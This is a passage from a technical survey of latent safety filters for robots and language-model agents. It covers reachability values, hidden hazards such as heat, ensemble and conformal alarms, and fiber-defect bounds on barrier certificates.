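In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac proposed applying the same theory to generative models. The latent state is the model's internal representation of a conversation, the action is its next output, and the user's possible responses are the disturbance. If a child asks a chatbot for help with cooking, advice to put a bowl in the microwave is harmless as text, but the child may choose a metal bowl. A filter that predicts the possible outcomes would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. The paper proves that a filter with an accurate monitor keeps the system out of the failure set whatever the task policy proposes, as long as the user's behaviour stays within an assumed range. But the failure set consists of states in which the model infers that harm may have occurred, so the theorem doesn't cover harm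 the model doesn't detect.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a filter of this kind, called ReGuard, by training a small language model on simulated outcomes. In a text-only driving task, it reached the goal safely in 77 percent of runs, compared with 85 percent for a filter that knew the true state and 40 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training. But its monitor recognised only 56 percent of the actions that led to failure. In a shopping task, ReGuard kept the cart within a 50-dollar budget from seven of eight starting carts, the same result as GPT-4o. Its spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, also a language model, raised the driver's success rate from 45 to 64 percent. The prompt already contained the correct manoeuvre, so this experiment tested whether ReGuard could persuade the driver, not whether it could find a safe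 action. All the training relied on simulators that report real consequences, such as a collision or an overspent budget, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks for language-model agents have no such simulator.

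## What happens when the learned state omits the hazard or the world model errs

A latent safety filter can be wrong if its latent state lacks a variable that safety depends on, such as the temperature of a pan. It can also be wrong if its world model predicts the next latent state badly, for instance in a situation that the recordings didn't cover. More recordings can improve the predictions, but they can't add a variable that the sensors never measured.

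In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (October 2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy chose hazards that a colour camera misses but another sensor detects, so they could train the same kind of filter with and without the missing information.

### A vehicle on a hot plate

The simulated vehicle drives on a plane with a round hot plate in the middle. Its state consists of two position coordinates, heading, speed and heat, which ranges from 0 to 1. The heat rises while the vehicle is on the plate and falls twice as fast elsewhere, and heat above 0.8 is a failure. A hotter vehicle looks brighter in the infrared images, but in the colour images a vehicle on the plate looks the same whatever its heat. If it has overheated, the colour images show it as burnt once it leaves the plate, even after it cools.

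Kim and colleagues recorded 4,000 random drives. They trained one world model on the colour images and another on both colour and infrared images, and computed a latent safety filter in each. They placed a cool, stationary vehicle on the plate to test the filters. The filter with infrared made the vehicle accelerate off the plate in time, but the colour-only filter kept it there and it overheated.

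Staying put is a good policy for the problem the colour-only filter solved. Its classifier could recognise overheating only from the burnt look, which never appears on the plate. Suppose it gives an ordinary-looking vehicle a margin of 1 and a burnt one a margin of −1, and one in five imagined departures ends with a burnt vehicle. Leaving then has an average value of 0.6, compared with 1 for staying. The policy therefore keeps the vehicle on the plate, where the classifier can't detect overheating, but this doesn't prevent the overheating.

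The world model keeps a running summary of the past, but it had little chance of learning to track the heat this way. The heat depends on how long the vehicle has been on the plate, so timing would have been enough if the vehicle had always started cool. However, the recorded drives started with a random amount of heat. Time on the plate therefore shows only how much the heat has risen, and the images can't be used to correct the estimate until the vehicle leaves. Training also started each imagined rollout from a segment of only five frames, which covers a quarter of a second.

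After five frames of history, a classifier on the colour-only latent state still wrongly labelled about 10 percent of all samples unsafe, compared with 3 percent with infrared. Vehicles that had cooled but still looked burnt probably account for many of these errors. The classifier also missed about 5 percent of the unsafe samples, compared with less than 1 percent with infrared. These averages include vehicles that have left the plate, where overheating is visible, so they probably understate the errors made while the vehicle is still on the plate, which is when the filter has to decide.

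### How much an image reveals

To detect such gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an observation $O$ and the safety label $Y$. This is the amount by which the observation reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(Y;O)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid O).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, its uncertainty in bits, and $H(Y\mid O)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after the observation. Nobody knows the true probabilities behind $H(Y\mid O)$, but any classifier that outputs a probability $\hat P(Y\mid O)$ gives a lower bound. Its average loss, $-\mathbb E[\log_2\hat P(Y\mid O)]$, is smallest when its probabilities are the true ones, and then it equals $H(Y\mid O)$. A worse classifier has a higher loss and makes the information look smaller. Dividing by $H(Y)$ puts the result on a scale where 1 means that the observation settles the label:

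$$\frac{I(Y;O)}{H(Y)}\ \ge\ 1+\frac{\mathbb E\big[\log_2\hat P(Y\mid O)\big]}{H(Y)}.$$

Suppose 10 percent of images are unsafe, so $H(Y)$ is 0.47 bits. A classifier that gives every image a 10 percent chance of failure has a loss of 0.47 bits and a score of zero. Treating every image as safe is still right 90 percent of the time, so accuracy is a poor test for rare failures. Now suppose 80 percent of the images are clearly safe, and each of the rest has an even chance of being unsafe. The remaining uncertainty is then 0.2 bits, and the score is 0.57.

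Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of each encoder. The table includes their two real-robot experiments, which used infrared as the second sensor for hot wax and touch as the second sensor for a bottle of rice.

| Normalised information about the present label | Colour | Second sensor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle | 0.182 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Wax | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |
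| Rice | 0.962 | 0.221 | 0.968 |

For the wax, the colour-only classifier was 87 percent accurate, which sounds adequate. Its score of 0.221 shows how little it knew.

A low score doesn't prove that the image lacks the information, because the encoder may have dropped it or the linear classifier may be too simple to extract it. In the wax experiment, the researchers computed the failure labels from the infrared images, so the true score for infrared is 1, but the estimate was 0.801. The estimate is also noisy, since the wax evaluation used only about four recordings. In the simulation, infrared alone scored slightly higher than infrared and colour together, although adding an image can't remove information.

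The measure also requires labels, so an engineer can compute it only for a hazard that somebody has already thought of and measured in some other way.

### Wax on a real hotplate

In the wax experiment, a Franka Research 3 arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72 °C. Colour images don't measure temperature, though they often show some melting around that point. The world models learned from 180 recordings in which a person raised and lowered the pan by remote control. During the tests, the task policy kept the pan on the hotplate, so the wax would overheat unless the filter intervened.

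Kim and colleagues compared three filters in 20 trials each. The first used only colour images, and the second used colour and infrared images. The third received only colour images, but during training its world model also had to reconstruct the matching infrared images. This technique, called multimodal supervision, needs the infrared camera only for collecting training data. The table converts the paper's pixel brightness into degrees, using the camera's range of 57 to 77 °C.

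| Filter | Lifted the pan | Average temperature at intervention | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 15% | 68.7 °C | 6.1 °C |
| Colour and infrared | 100% | 70.9 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Colour, trained to reconstruct infrared | 100% | 67.4 °C | 4.2 °C |

The colour-only filter often intervened before the wax was too hot, but its fallback policy then left the pan where it was. Its world model had not learned that lifting helps. In a test on recorded motions, the model wrongly predicted an unsafe outcome for 15 percent of samples, compared with 0.4 percent for the model with infrared. For one recording of a safe lift, it predicted overheating. If the model predicts that lifting is as dangerous as staying, the fallback policy will not favour lifting.

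Multimodal supervision corrected this, although the colour image contained no more information than before and the encoder's score, 0.15, was no better. A pan cools after it is lifted, whatever its temperature was, and a model trained to predict infrared images can learn this. The third filter therefore chose the right action but timed it poorly, intervening early and at widely varying temperatures. The experiment could not separate the effect of a better latent state from that of better predictions.

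With only twenty trials, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, running from 4 to 39 percent for the colour-only filter and from 80 to 100 percent for the other two. The difference is real, but its size is uncertain. A trial ended when the arm lifted the pan or when the filter's own classifier detected overheating, and the researchers used the best saved version of each policy. The labels came from the infrared camera rather than a separate thermometer, so the experiment also couldn't test how well infrared tracks the wax's temperature.

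The method reintroduces part of the designed state, because an engineer had to know that temperature was the missing variable and choose a sensor that measures it.

### A bottle that may be empty

In the third experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle over a plate, and more than five spilled grains of rice counted as a failure. A colour camera shows a spill clearly, which explains the score of 0.962 in the table. But it can't show in advance whether the bottle is full, and the score doesn't reflect this limitation because it concerns only the present label. A touch sensor on the gripper can help tell a full bottle from an empty one.

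The researchers trained on 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle. They then had a task policy spill rice from a full bottle 50 times and recorded each world model's predicted probability of a spill just before it happened. The colour-only model's prediction was below 20 percent in more than half the cases, while the prediction from the model with touch was that low only once.

Conformal calibration can correct this optimism because the camera records every spill afterwards. The filter in this experiment stops the arm if the predicted probability of a spill reaches a threshold. For a target error rate of 12 percent, the threshold is the sixth-lowest predicted probability among the 50 recorded spills. The threshold was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

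In new trials with a full bottle, both filters let 14 percent of runs end in a spill, close to the target rate. With an empty bottle, the filter with touch allowed the harmless pouring motion in 60 percent of runs, and the colour-only filter allowed it in 18 percent. Calibration made the colour-only filter about as safe as the filter with touch, but only by making it refuse most harmless motions. Calibration would be much harder for the hotplate with a colour camera alone, because the engineer couldn't tell which recorded runs had failed.

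### Disagreement between models

Errors in prediction are easier to detect than missing variables. One approach is to train several models on the same recordings and compare their predictions, which should agree where there is plenty of data and are likely to differ where there is little. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses this disagreement to extend the failure set to situations that the world model's training data barely covers.

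In one example, recordings of a simulated car never show it entering a certain forbidden region. When the world model predicts a drive into that region, the car jumps to a safe place elsewhere in the picture. An ordinary latent filter would classify the drive as safe.

Their method, UNISafe, trains $K$ small networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each network $k$ outputs a bell curve $p_k$, whose width represents the randomness of the outcome. The disagreement is

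$$D(z,u)=H_2\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H_2(p_k),\qquad H_2(p)=-\log\int p(z')^2\,dz'.$$

The first term measures the spread of all the predictions combined, and the second subtracts the average spread of the individual predictions. For two networks that predict one-dimensional curves of equal width, $D$ is zero if the curves coincide, however wide they are. It is 0.38 if their centres are two standard deviations apart, and it approaches 0.69 as they move further apart. $D$ therefore measures lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) rather than randomness in the outcome (aleatoric uncertainty).

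UNISafe adds $D$ to the latent state and changes the margin to

$$\min\big\{l(z),\ c\,(\bar D-D)\big\},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\bar D$ a threshold. A state now counts as a failure if the classifier detects one or if the networks disagreed too much about the step that led there. The rest of the reachability computation stays the same, so the fallback policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations before it reaches them.

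Conformal calibration sets $\bar D$ from held-out recordings so that most steps in a new recording of the same kind stay below it. This limits false alarms but not missed hazards, because nobody has examples of unfamiliar situations to calibrate on.

In a test with a forbidden region that never appeared in the data, the resulting value function correctly classified 95 percent of the unsafe states and 93 percent of the safe ones. This accuracy depends on how the threshold is calibrated. When Seo and colleagues raised it by 0.3, the function correctly classified only 43 percent of the unsafe states.

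They also had a simulated arm pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41 percent of runs without a filter, 30 percent with an ordinary latent filter and 20 percent with UNISafe. UNISafe left 8 percent of runs unfinished, compared with 1 percent for the ordinary filter. A version that also counted randomness as danger failed slightly less often, in 18 percent of runs, but left 28 percent unfinished. When the researchers replayed 50 recorded failures on a real Jenga tower, UNISafe prevented more collapses than the ordinary filter.

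UNISafe misses errors that all the networks share. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be biased even in familiar situations. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence from four simulated tasks, using the type of recurrent world model that many latent filters rely on. Berger and colleagues compared 50-step imagined rollouts with the simulator's output under the same actions. From unusual starting states, the disagreement between five networks started high but soon fell to ordinary levels, while the error in the predicted body positions grew. They suggest that imagined trajectories drift toward familiar parts of the latent space, where the networks agree again. From ordinary starting states, the disagreement stayed low throughout, although the error still grew.

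For UNISafe, the drop in disagreement after an unusual start is less worrying than the result for ordinary starting states. The value function keeps the smallest margin along a trajectory, so a single step above the threshold marks the whole trajectory as unsafe. From an ordinary start, however, disagreement may never cross the threshold.

### Thresholds that follow the value's errors

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, leave the training unchanged and adjust the filter's threshold while the robot runs. After each step, the filter can check its last judgement. It predicted the value $Q(z_t,u_t)$, and now that the next images have arrived, it can compute the target that the training would have used:

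$$R_t=l(z_t)-\gamma\max\{0,\ l(z_t)-V(z_{t+1})\}.$$

This is the discounted safety Bellman target rewritten as the present margin minus $\gamma$ times any amount by which the next value falls below that margin.

The score $S_t=\max\{Q(z_t,u_t)-R_t,\,0\}$ is positive only if the prediction was too optimistic.

Ordinary conformal calibration requires examples whose order doesn't matter, and the steps of a single run violate this. The method, ACoFi, therefore uses adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. It sets an allowance $q_t$ so that a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the past scores exceed it, and changes that fraction after every step:

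$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if $S_t>q_t$ and 0 otherwise. With the experimental settings $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, each error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each correct step raises it by 0.01. A run of errors therefore quickly makes the allowance larger. If $\alpha_t$ falls to about zero, the allowance becomes infinite and the filter switches to the fallback policy.

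The filter accepts the task policy's action only if its predicted value exceeds

$$q_t+\gamma\epsilon+(1-\gamma)\,l(z_t).$$

If the prediction is too high by no more than $q_t$, then $R_t\ge\gamma\epsilon+(1-\gamma)l(z_t)$. Since $R_t$ is at most $(1-\gamma)l(z_t)+\gamma V(z_{t+1})$, it follows that $V(z_{t+1})\ge\epsilon$.

Over $T$ steps, the share of errors differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\lambda)/(T\lambda)$, regardless of how the data are generated. If $\alpha_1$ is also 0.2, the share is at most 37 percent after 100 steps and about 22 percent after 1,000. The guarantee limits how often the filter misjudges its own learned value function, not how often the robot crashes.

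The experiments have the same limitation. In a simulated driving task with image observations, the learned value was negative in 140 of 1,000 steps with a fixed threshold and in 20 with ACoFi at $\alpha=0.1$. The average number of goals reached was 1.16 with the fixed threshold, 0.80 with ACoFi and 5.92 without a filter. Huriot and colleagues present the drop in negative values as fewer safety violations, but they didn't count collisions. They also trained the value function on the simulator's true distance to the nearest obstacle, which a robot with only a camera would not have.

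ACoFi does not detect errors that leave the value function consistent with itself. If a world model is wrong about the road, a value function trained inside it can be wrong in the same way before and after a step, in which case $Q$ and $R_t$ agree and the score stays at zero.

### The worst state near the prediction

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, measure the world model's error directly. At each step, the model predicts a latent state $\hat z_t$. Then the camera images arrive and the encoder computes $z_t$. The distance between the two,

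$$e_t=\|z_t-\hat z_t\|,$$

shows how wrong the prediction was. Adaptive conformal inference turns the recent distances into a radius $q_{t+1}$, with an upper limit $q_{\max}$ from held-out recordings. The filter then replaces the value of the predicted next state with the lowest value within that radius:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{z}\ V(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le\min\{q_{t+1},q_{\max}\}.$$

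A few steps of gradient descent approximate the minimum. While the predictions are good, the radius is small and the filter behaves as usual. At the start of a run, the filter has no prediction errors to use yet, so it uses the full radius $q_{\max}$.

In the braking car example from earlier sections, a predicted next state 48 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second has a value of 8. If distance and speed are treated as coordinates on one scale, as in a latent distance, the lowest value within a radius of 1 around that state is about 3.8. Within a radius of 2 it is −0.6, so the filter brakes.

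Cao and Bansal first tested a simulated car that suddenly travels 1.5 times as fast as in training when it enters a slippery zone. The prediction error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle. With UNISafe and ACoFi, the car collided. UNISafe's disagreement did not change noticeably, which is expected because it depends only on the latent state and the action, and the networks had all learned the same normal speed. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone because its value function indicated that the car was becoming safer.

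In a simulated task where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, the new method had the fewest failures under normal conditions. With delayed images or a changed model time step, UNISafe had fewer failures than the new method but often left the arm stalled, and the new method had the highest success rate.

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings with each of four filters under each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. Under normal conditions, all the filters prevented many failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new method and UNISafe still prevented many, but ACoFi and the ordinary latent filter prevented few. When the images were delayed by ten steps (two thirds of a second), the best of the other filters prevented half as many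 failures as the new method.

The hardware results are useful, but delayed images create exactly the mismatch that the method measures. The computation takes about 40 milliseconds per step instead of about 18, which is fast enough for an arm that runs at 15 steps per second.

The formal guarantee on the error is weak. With the hardware settings, there is at least a 75 percent chance that the share of steps where the error exceeds the radius is no more than 45 percent plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration recordings, and Cao and Bansal note that the filter's own recovery actions can violate this assumption. They call the method reactive and claim no formal guarantee of safety.

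Even a radius that always contained the true state would not guarantee safety. The filter uses the lowest value among the possible states, but each value is computed as if the controller will know which state it is in. The example of the obstacle in an unknown lane showed why this can fail. The method also reacts only after a prediction error, so it gives no warning of a failure that begins with the first error.

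### Whether a hidden hazard can raise an alarm

All three alarms depend on the latent state and the actions. Disagreement depends on $z_t$ and $u_t$, ACoFi's score on $z_t$, $u_t$ and $z_{t+1}$, and the prediction error on $z_t$ and $\hat z_t$. The program computes the latent states from past observations and actions. If a hot pan and a cool pan produce the same observations under the same actions, each alarm behaves the same way for both, so no threshold can make it go off only for the hot pan.

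On the hot plate, all three would probably stay low for both, even as the heat passes 0.8. The vehicle stands still and its picture doesn't change, so the scene is easy to predict and $e_t$ is small. If the recordings contain many such scenes, the networks agree. The learned value is the same before and after each step, so $Q$ and $R_t$ agree too.

A hazard that becomes detectable later can raise an alarm, but perhaps not in time. If the vehicle drives off the plate and turns out to be burnt, the prediction error may jump, but the failure has already happened. Ice can be detected before the failure because it changes how the car moves. When the driver brakes, the car slows less than the model predicts, and both the prediction error and ACoFi's score can rise. As the earlier example showed, the alarm comes too late if the driver first brakes at 12 metres while travelling at 10 metres per second.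 A brief test of the brakes at 60 metres would raise the alarm in time, but nothing in the three methods would prompt one.

UNISafe also leaves out a signal that could help with the bottle of rice. Half of the bottles in the recordings were empty, so the same tilt only sometimes caused a spill. Networks trained on these recordings should all predict a wide range of outcomes. UNISafe treats this randomness, which comes from partial observability, as noise and subtracts it, so the disagreement between the networks can be low and would tend to fall further with more recordings. The version that counted randomness as danger could respond to the bottle, but only because the camera eventually records the spill. It would not respond to the vehicle on the hot plate, whose future images are easy to predict as long as it stays there.

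Seo and colleagues, Huriot and colleagues, and Cao and Bansal tested their methods on collisions, falling blocks and a thrown tomato, all of which a camera can record. None tested a hazard like the heat of the plate. Unfamiliar lighting, for example, might still trigger an alarm there by chance. But UNISafe, ACoFi and Cao and Bansal's method all respond to an alarm by handing control to a fallback policy derived from the same world model, and the colour-only fallback left the wax on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials.

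## When a certificate on the learned state holds for the real system

A hot pan and a cool pan can look the same to a colour camera, in which case an encoder gives them the same latent state. A fiber is the set of all true states that an encoder maps to one latent state. A latent safety filter computes its decision from the latent state and the proposed action, so it makes the same decision about a given action for every state on a fiber, whatever network or formula it uses. If the action is safe in one of these states and leads to failure in another, the filter is wrong about at least one of them.

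If an encoder keeps only the braking car's distance and speed, it maps a car on a dry road and a car on ice to the same latent state whenever their distance and speed match. In the earlier example, the true values at 12 metres from the wall are 2 metres on the dry road and −13 metres on ice, so no function of the latent state can return both.

Different states can have the same latent state either because the sensors give them the same observation or because the encoder maps their different observations to the same latent state. A better encoder can separate them only in the second case.

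A certificate is a function whose properties prove safety. A certificate on the latent state can hold for the real system if the designer accounts for states the encoder merged and for the world model's prediction errors. Most of the theory concerns barrier functions rather than reachability values.

### An allowance for the model's error

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, start from the latent states that are safe beyond doubt. If $\mathcal F$ is the failure set and $E$ the encoder, the induced latent safe set is

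$$S_z=\{z:\ E(x)\ne z\ \text{for every } x\in\mathcal F\}.$$

A single failure state removes its whole fiber from this set, including any safe states on it.

Next comes the error of the latent dynamics. When the true state changes at the rate $f(x,u)$, the latent state changes at the rate $\partial E(x)\,f(x,u)$, where $\partial E$ is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives. The world model predicts the rate $f_z(z,u)$ instead. For a policy $\pi$ that acts on the latent state, let $\eta$ bound the difference over all relevant states:

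$$\big\|\partial E(x)\,f(x,\pi(z))-f_z(z,\pi(z))\big\|\le\eta,\qquad z=E(x).$$

Now take a barrier function $h(z)$ whose slope is at most $L$, and suppose that under the world model it never falls faster than $\alpha h$. On the true system its rate of change can differ from the predicted one by at most $L\eta$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}h(E(x))\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(E(x))-L\eta.$$

The right side is zero when $h=-L\eta/\alpha$, so a system that starts above this level can't fall below it. The allowance of $L\eta/\alpha$ accounts for the model's error. If every latent state with $h\ge -L\eta/\alpha$ belongs to $S_z$, the true system never enters the failure set.

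Lutkus and colleagues applied this to two vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The full state has six variables, and their encoder keeps three: the two coordinates of relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading. The unmodelled motion is at most 1 unit per second, $L$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 2, so the allowance is 0.5 and the barrier function is designed to keep the vehicles 5 units apart. In a simulation where the disturbance always pushed the vehicles together, the controlled vehicle reached its goal and kept the required distance. They chose this encoder by hand, and it keeps the relative position, which determines whether the vehicles are too close. They also learned an encoder for a cart that balances a pole, but they used it to study stability rather than safety and checked the theorem's conditions only approximately.

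A missing variable can affect this theorem through $\eta$ or through $S_z$. Grip changes how fast the car slows, so leaving it out makes $\eta$ large. The heat of the simulated vehicle on the hot plate doesn't change how its picture moves, so $\eta$ can stay at zero, but heat determines whether the vehicle has failed. If every view of a vehicle on the plate could belong to an overheated one, none of the corresponding latent states is in $S_z$, and the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

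The theorem also assumes that the encoder receives the true state. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) allows for error in that state. It represents the possible states by a zonotope, a convex shape that is easy to pass through a neural network, and computes a set that contains every possible encoding. The filter then searches for one action that satisfies the barrier condition at every point of this set. Requiring a single action for the whole set avoids the mistake illustrated by the example of the obstacle in an unknown lane.

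In simulation, a small helicopter with a load hanging from a rod had to fly through a gate. It succeeded in all five scenarios with this method, in two with a fixed allowance, and in one when the filter used a single estimate. The single-estimate version failed the easiest scenario but passed a harder one, so the exact scores mean little. In 4.1 percent of checks, the estimate looked safe but the worst point in the set did not. Wu and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee for the real system, because the latent model's error exceeded the allowance they had made for it. A better sensor would shrink their set of possible states but not a fiber.

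### The fiber defect

The induced safe set discards a fiber if it contains even one failure state. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, measure instead how much safety varies along it. Pick a reference state $x_z$ on each fiber. The fiber defect is the largest drop in the margin function from the reference to any other state on the fiber that the system can reach:

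$$D(z)=\sup_{x}\ \big[l(x_z)-l(x)\big].$$

Suppose the barrier function never exceeds the margin at the reference state, so $h(z)\le l(x_z)$. Then, at the true state $x$,

$$l(x)\ \ge\ l(x_z)-D(z)\ \ge\ h(z)-D(z)\ \ge\ -\Big(\frac{L\eta}{\alpha}+\bar D\Big),$$

where $\bar D$ is the largest defect on any reachable fiber. The first step is the definition of the defect, the second uses the condition on $h$, and the third is the result of Lutkus and colleagues. Since this lower bound is negative, it doesn't yet prove safety. The designer has to subtract both allowances from $h$ and check that the lowered function still satisfies the barrier condition.

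Their own example has a visible variable $x_1$ and a hidden one $x_2$, with

$$\dot x_1=u,\qquad \dot x_2=x_1-a\,x_2,\qquad l=1-x_1-\tfrac12x_2.$$

$x_1$ can represent the load on a motor and $x_2$ its temperature, which rises with the load and falls at a cooling rate $a$. The encoder keeps only the load. The load stays at 0.5 with no control input. The temperature starts between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent model is exact, and the barrier function $h=1-x_1$ is 0.5 throughout.

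| Cooling rate $a$ | Highest temperature | Fiber defect | Lowest true margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | No limit | Infinite | No limit |

The latent state is the same in every row, so the designer needs to know the cooling rate to decide how large an allowance to make.

In the last row, no allowance is enough. Mootz and colleagues prove that no certificate exists for a system like this when the hidden variable never affects the latent state, grows without limit, and lowers the margin without limit. A safe run and an unsafe run can then have the same latent states and actions forever, so no runtime alarm based only on those states and actions can distinguish them.

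All three conditions matter. If heat could lower the margin by at most 0.5, the designer could subtract 0.5 from $h$ and have a valid certificate. If the temperature affected the load slightly, say through an extra term $c\,x_2$ in the first equation, the designer could recover the temperature as $(\dot x_1-u)/c$. But with $c=0.01$, dividing by $c$ multiplies any error in the measured rate of change by 100.

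### Hidden modes that grow

For linear systems, with $\dot x=Ax+Bu$ and $z=Cx$, Mootz and colleagues give an almost exact condition for a certificate on $z$ to hold for the real system. Some combinations of the state variables, called hidden modes, may never affect $z$. Two states that differ only in hidden modes produce the same latent states and so receive the same actions. Their difference $d$ therefore obeys $\dot d=Ad$ whatever the controller does. Apart from borderline cases, each hidden mode either decays or grows.

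A margin function is called safety-detectable if it doesn't depend on any growing hidden mode. This is weaker than detectability, the standard condition in control theory, which allows no growing hidden modes at all.

Suppose the visible part of the state and the set of starting states are bounded, and the margin is a linear function of the state plus a constant. If the margin is safety-detectable, then the fiber defect is finite, and every barrier function that meets the earlier conditions carries over to the real system with a finite allowance. If the margin is not safety-detectable, no continuous certificate exists, provided the set of starting states contains a small ball around a state whose margin does not grow without limit.

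To prove the second half, take the trajectory $x(t)$ from the centre of that ball and two neighbours, $x(t)\pm\varepsilon e^{At}d$, where $d$ is a growing hidden mode on which the margin depends. All three have the same latent states. A certificate would have to stay below the lower of the neighbours' margins, which is

$$l(x(t))-\varepsilon\,\big|w^{\top}e^{At}d\big|,$$

where $w$ is the gradient of $l$. This has no lower limit, but a continuous function on a bounded set of latent states does.

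An engineer can check the condition using $A$, $C$ and $w$ before training a controller. Passing the check guarantees only that the allowance is finite. With a cooling rate of 0.05, the motor's temperature settles at 10 and the defect is 5, ten times the value of the barrier function.

Ordinary training can produce an encoder that fails this check. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies world models that learn to predict the next latent state rather than reconstruct images. An encoder could make prediction trivial by mapping every image to the same point, so a second loss term spreads the latent states out like a standard bell curve. The paper proves that both loss terms can reach their minimum while the encoder discards every unstable mode. If the stable part of a linear system evolves independently of the unstable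 part, the encoder can keep only the stable part and rescale it to the required spread, and the model can still predict the next latent state perfectly.

They tested this on a simulated cart-pole with camera images. A linear controller designed on such a world model balanced the pole in none of ten trials. They then replaced the spreading term with one that requires the model to recover the sequence of actions from the first and last latent states, and the same kind of controller balanced the pole in all ten. However, planners that search over action sequences succeeded in at least nine of ten trials even with the first model, so its encoder had kept some information about the pole.

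For linear systems, Toso and colleagues also prove that if sufficiently varied actions can be recovered perfectly, the encoder must keep every direction in which those actions can move the state. The proof doesn't cover hazards that the actions can't move.

### Sixty encoders for a cart-pole

Mootz and colleagues tested the two allowances on a cart-pole whose cart must stay within 2 metres of the centre of its track. The margin function is $1-|p|/2$, where $p$ is the cart's position. They began with an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. Leaving out the cart's position and speed doesn't reduce predictive accuracy, because they don't affect how the pole moves. In two simulated runs with identical latent states, the cart left one end of the track after 1.8 seconds in one run and the opposite end after 9 seconds in the other.

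They then trained 30 pairs of encoders that compress the four state variables into two numbers. One encoder in each pair had an extra loss term, a safety readout, which requires a linear function of the latent state to reproduce the cart's position. They built a barrier function from each encoder's best linear estimate of the position and compared the function's highest value with the sum of the two estimated allowances. If the sum is larger, the bound is vacuous, meaning that it can't establish safety for any latent state.

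| | Without readout | With readout |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error of the latent dynamics | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a non-vacuous bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

One encoder without the readout is missing from the table because its controller ran off the track. The encoders with the readout had a larger average error in their latent dynamics, so there would have been no reason to prefer them based on that error alone.

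The count of 29 depends on the barrier function's rate $\alpha$, because the first allowance is $L\eta/\alpha$. The count was 3 at a rate of 1, 19 at 2, 29 at 4 and 30 at 8. Without the readout, it was zero at every rate.

All 59 controllers in the comparison kept the cart on the track, so the result concerns how much can be proved about an encoder with the theory, not how safely the cart moves. Mootz and colleagues estimated the allowances from samples and say these estimates certify nothing. Their encoders also received the true state during training and use, which isn't available to a robot with only a camera.

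### Reachability values instead of barrier functions

The argument about fibers applies to any function of the latent state, including a reachability value. The defect, however, depends on whether it is computed from the margin $l$ or the true value $V$. On the braking car's fiber, the margin is 12 metres on both dry road and ice, so the defect in $l$ is zero and the missing grip appears in $\eta$. The defect in $V$ between these two roads is 15 metres.

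The allowance $L\eta/\alpha$ is harder to apply to a reachability value. The theorem lets $h$ fall slightly below zero, so the barrier condition must hold there too, and there it requires $h$ to rise. But the best action usually only holds a reachability value constant until the closest approach has passed. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues therefore rely on the condition only where the value is non-negative. This keeps the system in the safe set when the model is exact, but it doesn't bring the system back after an error.

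Suppose errors in the world model can lower a certificate's value by 0.02 at each step. A barrier function that recovers a tenth of any shortfall below zero per step can't fall below −0.2, where the recovery equals the loss. A reachability value has no such recovery, so at 15 steps a second it could fall from 1 to zero in little more than three seconds.

An engineer can account for this error by treating it as a disturbance of size up to $\eta$ in the reachability computation. The true latent state then follows one of the trajectories the computation considers. If the latent failure set also contains the encoding of every true failure state, a positive value again implies safety. But the bound $\eta$ must hold for every relevant state and action, and for a learned model, engineers can usually only estimate it from samples.

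Other conditions also fail in practice. The standard test for a barrier function, as Wang and colleagues state it, requires a continuously differentiable function, but reachability value functions have creases where they are not differentiable. Discounting can also break the barrier condition, even inside the apparent safe set. In the earlier chain of states that all lead to failure, the discounted value starts above zero and then falls below it, whatever action is taken.

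*A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) describes a value function that does satisfy the barrier condition. The function combines a discount with forward reachability, which follows the system forward from a set of states rather than backward from failure. The construction assumes the safe set has a smooth boundary. Lutkus and colleagues leave Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and control from images to future work.

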